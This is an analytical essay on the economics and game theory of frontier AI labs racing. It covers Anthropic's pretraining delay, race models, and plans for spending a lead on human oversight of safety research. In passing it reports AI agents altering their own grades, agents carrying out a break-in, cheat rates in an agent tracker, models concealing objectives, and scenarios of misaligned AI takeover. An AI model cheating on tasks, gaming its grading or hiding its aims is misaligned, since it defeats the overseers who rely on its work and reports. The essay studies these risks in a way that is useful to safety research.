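Anthropic may well need money. By its market debut on November 19, it had committed $900.9 billion to infrastructure, mostly over many years, which is more than 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter pace. A company with such commitments depends on continued fast growth, so a delay that slowed its growth could matter to investors even if the company lost no customers.

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He said that no specific incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). "A six-week delay is very substantial," he wrote (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's next model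 slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares jumped on the news.

The jump in the share price suggests that investors didn't panic, but it is poor evidence that they reward caution. Ten days earlier, on their second day of trading, the shares had fallen more than 10%. In *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn*, Dina (2026) links that fall to a wider sell-off in AI stocks. Because outside events can move the price this much, we can't tell how much of the jump was due to the announcement. Amodei's essay also asked for rules that would slow the whole industry, and shareholders may have liked the prospect of slower rivals.

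The delay may not have been news to investors. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reported on November 19 that the prospectus had already disclosed a delay of over a month in pretraining a new frontier model, to improve safeguards against model theft. If this was the same delay, investors knew about most of it when they bought their shares.

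### Mythos Preview and Anthropic's growth

Anthropic's longest recent wait before selling a model to ordinary customers was about two months. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview but, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability, gave it only to selected organizations that would use it to secure their software. On June 9 it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with a safeguard that sends some requests to a weaker model.

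The wait has had little visible effect on Anthropic's revenue. The first two quarterly figures below come from Huxiu, and the third comes from *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

| Quarter of 2026 | Anthropic's revenue | Growth on the quarter before | What the labs held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | | |
| Second | $11.6 billion | 144% | Anthropic withholds Mythos Preview from general sale until June |
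| Third | $16.8 billion | 45% | OpenAI pauses part of its training in July and releases GPT-6 Astra in September |

Anthropic kept its best model off the market for most of the quarter in which its revenue more than doubled and it made its first quarterly operating profit, $974 million. It also overtook OpenAI as the most valuable AI lab, at $965 billion, in the month before June 5, 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*). Growth slowed in the third quarter, when customers could buy Fable 5 throughout.

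The delay may still have cost Anthropic revenue. If selling Mythos from April had added a fifth to second-quarter revenue, the delay would have cost the company $2.3 billion, and the quarter would still have looked very strong. Nobody knows what Anthropic would have earned without the delay, and it was already growing very fast. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, puts its growth up to the spring at about tenfold a year, compared with three- to fourfold for OpenAI.

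Anthropic may also have lost little by waiting. Todd notes that Mythos cost about five times as much as the model before it and that the company was growing faster than the supply of computing power could support for long. If Anthropic couldn't have served Mythos to everyone in April, part of the delay would have happened anyway. The restricted release was also good publicity, because calling a product too powerful to sell is effective advertising.

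Anthropic also delayed the model because it worried about what hackers would do with it, not because safety research was slow. Much of the remedy was to put safeguards around the model and give defenders a head start. The episode shows that a lab with a strong model can keep it off the market for two months and still prosper, though a lab with a weaker model might not.

### OpenAI's pause and GPT-6 Astra

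OpenAI's two-week pause after the break-in at Hugging Face came during training, when a pause sets a lab back more. In September the company released GPT-6 Astra, which Axios says shows major gains in science, coding, cybersecurity and professional work. Within a week, OpenAI revealed that a more powerful, unreleased model had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics.

OpenAI evidently didn't lose its competitive position by pausing one kind of training for two weeks. The pause may have delayed Astra by two weeks, or not at all if other work filled the time. Meanwhile Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". By his account, OpenAI had kept up with its competitors while its safety work fell behind, which is to be expected when a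 lab doesn't delay releases for safety work.

OpenAI's pause also came after a failure, so safety accounts for only part of the delay. The company would have had to rebuild its research systems more securely even if it cared only about speed, because an agent that can alter its own grades ruins the experiments it runs.

### What the revenue comparison can settle

Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic struggled in the third quarter relative to OpenAI and others. Anthropic had done best in the spring, when it was the lab holding back a model. In both periods, the lab that held something back did well, which at face value suggests that caution helps a lab compete.

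A more likely explanation is that strong labs are freer to be cautious. A company with a model months ahead of the field can wait two months with little harm to its position, while one that is behind rarely chooses to wait. The known cases of restraint therefore come mostly from labs that were about to do well anyway. Measuring how much delay hurts a lab's position would require comparing labs in similar positions that chose differently, and there are too few frontier labs to do that.

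Mowshowitz also lists explanations for the third quarter that don't involve pauses: the good reception of Astra, customers' dislike of several of Anthropic's Opus models, problems over how long Anthropic retains data from Fable, and a possible seasonal dip. Astra arrived in the last month of the quarter, so it can't explain much of that quarter's revenue. Anthropic's growth was slow only by its own standards. Its revenue grew 45% in three months, which would multiply it by about four and a half if kept up for a year, more than OpenAI's earlier trend.

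More fundamentally, none of these cases tests the effect of keeping people in charge of safety research. Anthropic and OpenAI both gave AI more of their research during 2026, and neither disclosed how much slower its safety work would have been if people had made more of the decisions. The cases put a rough limit on how much competitive position a leading lab loses through delays of two weeks to two months. They don't show how much it would lose by falling 1.4 months further behind with every model, which would add up to more than four months after three models.

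### What Anthropic tells its investors

Anthropic warns in its prospectus that safety measures may slow its capability gains compared with competitors and affect its revenue growth, and that its directors' duty to weigh the public benefit may conflict with shareholders' financial interests. Lawyers include such warnings to protect a company from claims that it didn't disclose a risk, so they show that something could happen but give little indication of how likely it is. Still, unlike statements in a blog post, these carry legal liability.

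As Mowshowitz reads the filing, the greater competitive danger for Anthropic is failing at its core plan of "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement. The company states that its business will lose to rivals if it doesn't achieve this. It also will not slow its development alone, except to let in outside evaluators. A month after the filing, however, it did so by delaying its next model by six weeks.

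On this account, a lab must automate its capabilities research to survive, and it could still let people direct its safety research. But that automation would make new models arrive faster, which would put the lab in the bottom row of the table, where the safety team finishes barely a third of its work on time. The more the plan speeds up capabilities research, the less safety work a human-directed team can finish on time.

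Anthropic's prospectus warns investors that safety may limit the company's growth, but also that automating safety research may leave it unable to tell whether its models are safe. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, according to the filing, Claude increasingly performs the company's research, "including our safety research". Misaligned models could undermine that research or introduce flaws into the training of their successors. The company adds that models have become better at concealing their objectives, so its ability to measure their alignment may decline.

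### Safety work that earns money

Amodei argues that companies can compete on safety and still succeed commercially. The simplest version of this argument is that companies want AI agents that reliably do the tasks they are given. An agent that fakes a result makes more work for the company than one that admits failure, because somebody has to find the fake.

Agents differ greatly in this respect. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which records how often agents cheat on tasks in 25 scenarios:

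| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

At these rates, a customer who ran 1,000 such tasks would have to find about eight faked results from GPT-6.2 Astra and more than 500 from Grok 4.7. If each took an engineer an hour to find and redo, the difference would be roughly 12 working weeks. Agents probably cheat less often on ordinary tasks than in Gray Swan's scenarios, which would make the real saving smaller, but a customer could easily pay more for GPT-6.2 Astra and still save money overall.

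The tracker measures finished models, so a low rate doesn't show how a lab organized its safety research. The rates for Google's two models differ almost eightfold, so knowing which company made a model tells you little about its rate. OpenAI has the lowest rate, but it also had the year's most serious break-in, which earlier agents carried out. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate can't explain OpenAI's good third quarter, since even GPT-6 Astra came out only in September.

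Customers pay for safety they can observe. They can tell when an agent fakes a test result, and automated scoring can detect it too, which is why agents are already good at fixing such failures. But customers can't observe whether a model would behave differently if it had the chance to escape control. Human judgment matters most in research on questions like this, and the market pays for that research only indirectly, through a lab's reputation. The State of AI points out that talk of existential risk has helped Anthropic differentiate its products, but that kind of reputation depends at least as much on whether a lab seems careful as on whether it is.

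Preventing incidents saves time as well as money. OpenAI's incident stopped one kind of training for two weeks. A human check that delays training by one day per project makes up for the delay if it prevents at least one such stoppage in every 14 projects. The case for checking is stronger once the lab includes the cost of repairs and lawsuits, such as the one California later brought over the break-in.

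Liability should give a lab a financial reason to be careful even when customers can't see the care it takes, because the lab would have to pay for the harm. This works for accidents of ordinary size. For a catastrophe, Anthropic warns in its filing that the losses may be more than any single insurer, and perhaps the whole insurance industry, could cover. A company also can't pay out more than it owns. A lab worth a trillion dollars that risks causing ten trillion dollars of damage would bear at most a tenth of the loss, so the threat of lawsuits gives it far less reason to slow down than the danger justifies.

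## What models of technology races predict about human oversight

How much a lab loses by keeping people in charge of its safety research depends on what its rivals do, and their choices depend partly on what they expect the lab to do. Researchers have used game theory to model this kind of interdependence in AI races since at least 2013. Their models have no variable for human direction, but most have one for safety, which a developer can give up for speed. If safety is taken to mean the share of research decisions that people keep, the models predict how much human oversight would survive a race, though this substitution doesn't always fit well.

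### Teams that trade safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s finishes first. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster.

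A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If another team's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0, a team doesn't care who wins. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

When the teams all know one another's capabilities, the outcome depends on the top two. Let Δ be the leader's advantage in capability. To overtake a leader with safety s, the runner-up must choose a safety level below s − Δ, so its AI would work with probability at most s − Δ. If it lets the leader win instead, its expected payoff is s(1 − e). Overtaking is therefore worthwhile only if s is above Δ/e. In equilibrium, the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/e, or full safety if Δ/e is above 1, and wins.

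If the leader is 0.3 ahead and enmity is 0.5, it leaves 60% of its research decisions to people and runs a 40% risk of disaster. If enmity rises to 1, or the lead shrinks to 0.15, it can leave only 30% to people and the risk rises to 70%. The leader wins in all these cases, but it would also have won if both teams had left every decision to people, so racing makes the winner's AI more dangerous without changing who wins.

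If the leader in the first case leaves every decision to people whatever its rival does, the runner-up can overtake it while still leaving almost 70% of its own decisions to people. The risk of disaster therefore falls from 40% to 30%, a quarter of the reduction the teams could achieve if both left every decision to people. But the leader's expected payoff falls from 0.6 to 0.35, so the policy isn't stable.

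Armstrong and colleagues also give formulas for the average risk over all the capabilities that chance might hand out. With μ = 1, they yield these figures:

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

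When teams know everyone's capability, adding more teams raises the risk because it shrinks the leader's advantage. The average gap between the top two is μ/3 with two teams and μ/6 with five. The risk is lowest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own, because a team that knows it is weak takes more risks to catch up, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind has to do the same.

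μ, which measures how much a team's capability counts compared with what it can gain by giving up safety, matters more than any of this. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and private knowledge of capability, raising μ from 1 to 4 cuts the risk from 56% to about 5%. When μ is 4, going from two teams to five lowers the risk slightly. Labs have little reason to remove people from decisions if talent and computing power decide the race and removing people adds little speed. The rough estimate that full automation would make a leading lab's progress on algorithms only about 1.4 times faster suggests that this was still largely the case in late 2026.

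Lower enmity helps everybody. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which concerns promises to share extreme profits from AI, uses the same model to calculate teams' expected payoffs. When μ = 1 and two teams know each other's capability, lowering enmity from 1 to 0.5 raises each team's expected payoff from 0.17 to 0.44, because a disaster is less likely and losing to a successful rival is less bad.

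The percentages are not forecasts, because the model represents human oversight poorly. It treats every unit of safety alike, but a lab under pressure could let AI approve the experiments and lose little safety.

The model also assumes that disaster is certain once people keep no decisions. Assuming a lower risk makes the race safer overall but leaves people in charge of fewer decisions. For example, say full automation leads to disaster only one time in five. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the runner-up would then give up all its human decisions if that let it win. The leader could therefore keep only 30% of its own rather than 60%, and the risk of disaster would be 14% instead of 40%.

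### Two labs and four outcomes

In a simpler game without degrees of safety, two equal labs each decide whether to keep people in charge of safety research or to automate it. Suppose each lab gets a payoff of 4 if both keep people in charge and 2 if both automate, and a lab gets 0 if it alone keeps people in charge. If the payoff for automating alone is 5, each lab does better by automating whatever the other does, but if it is 3, each does better by making the same choice as the other.

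| The lab's choice | Payoff if the rival keeps people in charge | Payoff if the rival automates |
|---|---|---|
| Keep people in charge | 4 | 0 |
| Automate, in a prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 2 |
| Automate, in a stag hunt | 3 | 2 |

If the payoff for automating alone is 5, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each lab does better by automating whatever its rival does, so both automate and get 2 each, although they would have got 4 each if both had kept people in charge. If the payoff is 3, the game is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. A lab that expects its rival to keep people in charge then does best by doing the same. This game has two equilibria, one in which both labs keep people in charge and one in which both automate.

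In the stag hunt, the lab's best choice depends on the probability p that its rival will keep people in charge. Keeping people in charge has an expected payoff of 4p, while automating has an expected payoff of 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Keeping people in charge is therefore the better choice when p is greater than two-thirds. In the prisoner's dilemma, automating has an expected payoff of 2 + 3p, which is more than 4p even if the lab is certain that its rival will keep people in charge.

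*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) analyzes the general form of this game. A lab's threshold depends on how much it loses by showing restraint alone and how much it gains by matching a rival's restraint. In the stag hunt above, any one of these changes lowers the threshold from two-thirds to a half: raising the payoff for joint restraint from 4 to 5, raising the payoff for restraint alone from 0 to 1, lowering the payoff for automating alone from 3 to 2, or lowering the payoff when both automate from 2 to 1. Customers who stay loyal to a slower lab raise the payoff for restraint alone, and liability for accidents lowers the payoff for automating alone.

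Askell and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain why drug companies, which also profit from being first, don't race to the bottom on safety. Regulators, courts and customers penalize companies that sell dangerous drugs. The three researchers, all at OpenAI when they wrote the paper, thought these pressures were weaker in AI.

The threshold can be much lower than two-thirds. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) models the United States and China deciding whether to race to superintelligence. Each country gets 10 if both hold back, 1 if both race, 2 if it races alone and 0 if it holds back alone. With these payoffs, a country should hold back if its rival is more than 11% likely to do so, and the paper concludes that an agreement to hold back could work even if inspections were far from perfect. The payoffs reflect Katzke and Futerman's view that a race threatens both countries'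 survival. A lab would value joint restraint ten times as highly as a race only if it took the risk of catastrophe very seriously.

In all these calculations, the rival's choice doesn't depend on the lab's. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the prisoner's dilemma partly on the grounds that racing makes opponents more likely to race. Suppose a lab moves first and in public, and its rival copies it 80% of the time. Even with the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma, keeping people in charge then gives the lab an average payoff of 3.2, compared with 2.6 for automating. Keeping people in charge has the higher average payoff as long as the rival copies the lab more than about 71% of the time. This argument doesn't help a lab whose rivals can't see what it does or don't care.

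### What decides which game the labs are in

The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt differ here only in whether a lab would gain by automating when its rival hasn't. It would gain if the business it wins through speed is worth more than the extra danger it brings on itself. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* calls the labs' situation "the classic prisoner's dilemma", but the labs' complaint that none can slow down alone fits a stag hunt equally well, because a lab that holds back alone gets a payoff of 0 in both games.

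Whether the race is a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma probably depends on whether labs automate only their safety research or all their research. A lab that automates only its safety research gains little that customers notice, so the game could easily be a stag hunt if the lab sees any danger in automating. A lab that automates all its research while its rival holds back gains far more, which makes a prisoner's dilemma more likely.

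The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, shows that the answer also depends on whether the labs' risks add up. In his game, each of two players decides whether to start recursive self-improvement. Starting it brings a player a benefit of 1 and causes expected damage of r to both players. If both start, the damage might be 2r, or it might still be r because a second attempt adds no new danger. Working through his payoffs for every level of r gives:

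| Expected damage r | If the risks add up | If they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Below ½ | Both start, and both gain | Both start, and both gain |
| Between ½ and 1 | Prisoner's dilemma | Both start, and both gain |
| Above 1 | Neither starts | Stag hunt |

Conitzer compares the strangest case, in the bottom right of the table, to two tenants who share a house that may be extremely flammable. If one lights candles, the other might as well light them too, because the house will burn down anyway if it is flammable. Neither would light candles if they lived there alone. A player in this position should hold back if the probability that the other will hold back is greater than 1/r, which is two-thirds when r is 1.5 and one-third when r is 3.

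The same analysis applies to the choice of whether to hand safety research over to AI. Suppose the AIs doing this research at every lab share a blind spot, such as an inability to recognize when models like themselves conceal their aims. If one lab's research fails for that reason, the others' will too, so the risk doesn't grow with each lab that automates. If failures instead come from accidents, such as a faulty experiment that nobody rechecks, each lab that automates adds its own risk. Conitzer thinks the truth is probably in between.

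Race models already account for the objection that a lab has every reason to be careful because it would suffer from any disaster it caused. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a disaster gives every team a payoff of 0, and in Conitzer's game both players bear r. Shared danger stops a race only if it is large enough compared with the prize, and each lab judges for itself whether it is.

One optimistic lab can be enough to start a race. Suppose one lab estimates r at 0.25 and the other at 1.5. The optimistic lab automates whatever the other does. If each lab that automates adds to the total risk, the pessimistic lab still holds back, because it expects automating to add more danger than benefit. If the risks don't accumulate this way, the pessimistic lab automates too, because holding back would no longer prevent anything. Persuading the less worried lab of the danger may therefore matter more than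 reassuring the more worried one.

The economist Li Gan (2026) quantifies the difference between a lab's interest and the industry's in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In the model, three labs choose how much computing power to devote to capabilities research. Arriving earlier improves a lab's chance of a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab wipes out the future profits of all three. Delay gives safety knowledge time to build up, which lowers the cumulative hazard. When the probability of catastrophe is small, the cumulative hazard is close to that probability. Acting together, the labs would accept another month's delay if it lowered the cumulative hazard by 0.0025. A lab acting alone would require a reduction of 0.083, or 33 times as much.

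Most of that difference comes from competition for the prize. Without it, a lab that counted only its own third of the danger would have a requirement of just 0.0075. But Gan set the strength of the competition so that the labs would race at an assumed speed. He took the 75% chance of catastrophe at that speed from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. When he lowers that chance to 25%, the requirement falls from 33 times the joint one to about 7 times. The model shows how labs can keep racing even when they would all share in a disaster, but it doesn't measure how hard real labs are racing.

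In Conitzer's table, a rule against automating would improve the outcome only in the prisoner's dilemma and, if both labs would otherwise automate, in the stag hunt. In the other games, it would either forbid automation that benefits both labs or require what they would do anyway.

The length of the race also matters. In *To regulate or not* (2019), developers who follow safety procedures pay an extra cost and advance one step per round, while those who ignore them advance faster but run a personal risk. If unsafe developers move 1.5 times as fast, they finish a three-step race one round earlier and a 30-step race ten rounds earlier. In a short race, the prize for winning can easily outweigh everything developers earn along the way, but those earnings count for more as the race gets longer.

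### When labs can see and answer each other

Labs release models every few months, publish figures about their own automation and hire one another's staff, so they choose repeatedly and can see some of what their competitors do. Askell and colleagues argue that one-off games therefore make cooperation look harder than it is, because in a repeated game each lab can reward competitors that show restraint and punish those that don't.

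Suppose the two labs play the prisoner's dilemma every quarter, and each will automate permanently once it sees the other do so. A lab that automates first gains one point in the quarter before its rival reacts (5 instead of 4) and loses two in every quarter after that (2 instead of 4). Neither lab can expect to gain by automating first as long as the race has at least a one-in-three chance each quarter of continuing to the next.

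Slow detection weakens this threat. If the race has a 90% chance of continuing each quarter, restraint is still the better choice when the rival would take ten quarters to notice a defection. If the chance is 50%, because somebody may soon win, restraint is the better choice only if the rival would notice within one quarter. Labs that expect recursive self-improvement soon are closer to the second case. Askell and colleagues likewise point out that very rapid development would make the race more like a game played only once.

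Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can see each other's progress and respond immediately. Each firm chooses a development speed from zero to one, while safety research advances at a fixed speed g between those limits. Once the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a constant risk of a disaster that would end their profits. The model also covers a risk that grows with the firm's lead over safety research. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own progress and fall at rate β with its rival's.

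If both firms race instead of keeping pace with safety research, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). When the danger is below that figure, both firms prefer racing, and they race. A firm that slows to the pace of safety research while its rival races gives up profit growth of (1 − g)α. When the danger is above this higher figure, a leader is better off slowing down even if its rival never does, so universal racing is no longer an equilibrium. Between the two figures, the firms may race or keep pace with safety research, depending on what each expects the other to do.

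Between the two figures, there is no prisoner's dilemma, because neither firm can get far ahead before the other responds. Fudenberg and Koh prove that firms can sustain joint restraint under these conditions whenever it is better for both than racing. Secrecy brings the dilemma back, because a firm whose progress stays hidden for a time L can build a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival reacts. In the middle range, restraint then holds only if L is short enough. Abandoning human direction is particularly easy to hide, since a rival might see a lab's new model months later and still not know whether people or AI had judged the safety research behind it.

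In *Racing to the Precipice*, by contrast, more information makes the race more dangerous, but the information is of a different kind. Teams learn how capable their rivals are and then choose once, so a close rival is a reason to take risks. In the newer model, firms learn what their rivals are doing and can still respond. A lab that wants others to keep people in charge should therefore show how it makes its decisions, and it has less reason to advertise how close it is to the frontier.

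When firms can't restart after stopping, as in Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), even good information has a drawback. Each firm would like the other to stop first. If a firm can quickly confirm that its rival has stopped, it loses little by waiting, so both may wait. In the version with a constant environment, firms that think their rival is probably the kind that never stops will race until disaster. With moderate trust, both immediate stopping and endless racing are equilibria, and with high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answered as a stag hunt player would when he said in January 2026 that he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew all his competitors would pause too.

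People in experiments also respond strongly to each other. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the race would last. Unsafe choices immediately brought faster progress and more money, but they added to the participant's own risk, which was capped at 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Appetite for risk did not fully explain these choices, because early habits, the opponent's behavior and the fear of falling behind also mattered. Companies have boards and lawyers and may behave differently, but the result suggests that a few early unsafe moves could turn a stag hunt, in which both sides do best by cooperating, into a race.

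### What slow safety research does to the race

Human direction slows safety research, which can encourage racing in Fudenberg and Koh's model. When α = 2, β = 1 and safety research advances at 90% of the firms' top speed, firms can sustain joint restraint once the danger reaches 0.1 per unit of time, and universal racing stops being an equilibrium above 0.2. If safety research advances at only half of top speed, these thresholds rise to 0.5 and 1. A danger of 0.3 would rule out universal racing in the faster case, but in the slower case the firms would always race because waiting for safety research would reduce their growth too much.

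In Gan's model, keeping people in charge would also make the race more dangerous if it merely slowed safety research everywhere. When safety research produces a quarter less knowledge per month, the model's three labs put 95% of their computing power into capabilities research instead of 50%, and the probability of catastrophe rises from 75% to 89%. When it produces a quarter more, the probability falls to 66%, though it would fall to 63% if the labs did not respond by racing faster.

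The case for human direction is that it produces more reliable knowledge. Some checks raise a lab's output by catching errors, as critics of race models point out. Labs in a race will keep these checks without any agreement, because dropping them would slow the labs down. The dilemma applies to the remaining checks, which catch errors that would harm the lab much later or would mainly harm other people.

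With fixed computing power, a fully automated lab was estimated earlier to progress 1.8 times as fast as a human-directed one. Assuming all the human-directed lab's findings were sound, it would still produce more real knowledge per month if over 44% of the automated lab's apparent findings were false or useless. A share that high is implausible for research on failures that a good benchmark can measure. It is more plausible for questions without a score, given how often models approve unsound research proposals. False findings could also lead a lab to release a dangerous model.

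Conitzer goes further and calls fully automated alignment research "a contradiction in terms", because people would first have to align the AI that does the research. That would be the last alignment work they did, and if they got it wrong, the speed of the research that followed would not make up for the mistake. He still thinks help from highly capable AI is a good idea, and his objection allows people to hand over most of the work as long as they keep judging it.

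*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) models developers who divide their resources between safety and performance. It finds that cheaper computing power can make them safer or less safe, depending on whether safety or performance grows faster as a result. Cheaper AI labor could also have either effect, but because AI systems are still poor judges of safety proposals, it would tend to speed up capabilities research more than the part of safety research that most needs people.

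A lab that keeps people in charge may race harder because of it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "Saviour's Trap", in which players who differ in their safety efforts also differ in how likely they think their own AI is to be safe. A careful lab that believes it is the safest can see extra value in winning. It might let AI run its capabilities research at full speed and cite its human-directed safety research as the reason it should finish first.

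If one lab in Gan's model slows its capabilities research almost to a stop, its two rivals cut the share of computing power they spend on capabilities research from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. This reduction is 27% of what the same limit would achieve if it applied to all three labs, which happens to be close to the quarter in the two-team example from *Racing to the Precipice*. In both models, restraint by one lab makes its rivals a little more careful, but the restrained lab gives up most of its chance of winning.

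## Spending a lead on human judgment

A lab that is ahead of its rivals can slow down for a while without falling behind. It could use that time to have people choose research questions and check results, work it would otherwise leave to AI. How much time it gets depends on the size of its lead, how much it slows down and whether its rivals speed up.

### How long a lead lasts

Suppose a lab's nearest rival would need L months to reach the lab's present level. If the rival keeps its pace and the lab slows to a fraction v of that pace, the rival gains 1 − v months on the lab every month, so the lead lasts L/(1 − v) months. For example, a lab with a six-month lead that slows to 60% stays ahead for 6/0.4, or 15 months. In that time it makes as much progress as it normally would in nine months.

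People at the lab have gained six extra months, exactly the lead they started with. The total is the same at any pace, but the lab can choose when people get the extra time. A complete stop uses up the six months at once, while working at 90% pace spreads them over five years.

A lab can also lose its lead because a rival speeds up. If the lab keeps its old pace while its rival automates and moves 1.9 times as fast (the increase METR measured at Anthropic), a six-month lead is gone in 6.7 months.

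| Lead at the start | Lab stops, rival keeps its pace | Lab at 60% pace, rival keeps its pace | Lab keeps its pace, rival 1.9 times as fast | Lab at 60% pace, rival 1.9 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1 month | 2.5 months | 1.1 months | 0.8 months |
| 3 months | 3 months | 7.5 months | 3.3 months | 2.3 months |
| 6 months | 6 months | 15 months | 6.7 months | 4.6 months |
| 12 months | 12 months | 30 months | 13.3 months | 9.2 months |

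The last two columns are too pessimistic for a lab that uses AI as heavily as its rivals do but doesn't let it make decisions. Full automation would make a leading lab's progress on algorithms about 1.4 times as fast, by the earlier rough estimate. A six-month lead would last about 15 months against a rival with that advantage.

If people direct the safety research but not the capabilities research, the lab loses ground only while capabilities research waits for safety results. In the earlier example, human-directed safety work took 5.4 months per model. Against rivals that don't wait for safety results, a three-month lead lasts almost a year if they build a new model every four months, but less than five months if they build one every two months. In the second case, the rivals catch up before people have finished checking the lab's first model.

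### Racing first and pausing late

The simplest plan is to keep the lead for as long as possible. The lab moves as fast as its rivals until its models are nearly too dangerous to develop further. Then it stops capabilities research and puts its staff and processors to work on alignment until its rivals catch up. To keep its lead until then, the lab has to move as fast now as its rivals will when they reach its present level. If they are going to automate their capabilities research, the lab has to automate its own first.

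A late pause could give a lab more AI research than its staff could judge. Suppose the lab can run the equivalent of 15,000 researchers, each working 15 times as fast as a person. In a one-month pause, they would do as much research as one person would do in 225,000 months. If a person needed only an hour to judge each month's worth, judging all of it within the month would take about 1,400 people working full time. A lab with 100 competent judges could check 7% of it in that time.

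*Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarizes a more detailed version, which the researchers Ryan Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen call Plan C. It is meant for a responsible lab that is one to twelve months ahead and whose leaders would accept a slowdown of several months. The lab prepares until AI has sped up research labor about threefold, which Anthropic has already passed if Cotra's estimate of four to nine times is right. After that, the lab has to guard against models that might secretly work against it, while getting as much safety research from them as it can. It pauses once its models are capable enough to automate both AI research and safety research, whether or not anyone can trust them to.

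Greenblatt and Larsen put the pause that late because more capable models do more safety research per month. They wouldn't normally make the models more capable still before handing over, because they expect human understanding to be the bottleneck by then. The lab would have to hold smarter models back until people understood the models' research well enough to know it was correct. In Plan C, the lead mainly gives people time to find out whether the models are deceiving them, and whether the models do good work on questions that nobody can easily check.

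All this checking is meant to make human direction unnecessary. At the end of the pause, the lab hands over to AIs, which develop their own successors and make the strategic decisions. The lab has to keep part of its lead for them, since they'll need time to work safely too. In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, Greenblatt guesses that well-prepared AIs would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with a small or moderate lead, such as one month. A lab three months ahead would then have two months for work directed by people. He also expects that nobody will know at the time how much of a lead the AIs need.

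Greenblatt and Larsen think a lab following no plan would probably drift into the same situation, with people nominally in charge but too slow to follow what is going on. They consider that worse than a deliberate handover. They are not very hopeful about Plan C either, and call a takeover by misaligned AI "arguably the most likely outcome".

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, sees a larger role for people. He argues that AIs could match the best human experts at alignment research while people evaluated the work as it came in and stepped in only when they found a problem. He is most optimistic about research that experiments or formal proofs can check. Extra months would help human judges most with alignment research that is closer to philosophy, where they can only assess an argument by thinking about it.

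Carlsmith adds that a lab needs computing power, money, staff, its leaders' attention and data as well as time. Data is scarce because alignment is a young field with few examples of good work and few experts who can give feedback. A lab could use part of a pause to have its experts write careful judgments, which would settle the questions at hand and give AI something to learn from. But the lab would have to start early, since experts can't produce years of examples in two months.

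### Plans with more time and with less

Plan C is one of four plans, A to D, that differ in who is willing to slow down. Plan A needs governments. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario from July 2026, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's writers, explains in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* that the deal would forbid rapid progress through automated AI research and require labs to publish their training methods. Publishing would leave a lab with little lead, so the time for human judgment would come from the deal instead.

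At the other extreme, Plan D describes a lab that won't spend its lead. *Ten people on the inside* considers what about ten concerned employees could do there on a minimal budget. It recommends that researchers outside the company prepare work those employees can use, because far more of the people worried about the risk would be outside than inside.

| Plan | Who is willing to slow down | Time for safety | What people could do with it |
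|---|---|---|---|
| A | The US and Chinese governments | About ten years in *AI 2040* | Direct a long research program and check its results |
| B | A government that helps the leading lab hold rivals back | More than in Plan C | Study the models for longer before handing over |
| C | The leading lab | Most of a lead of 1 to 12 months | Test whether AI can take over safety research |
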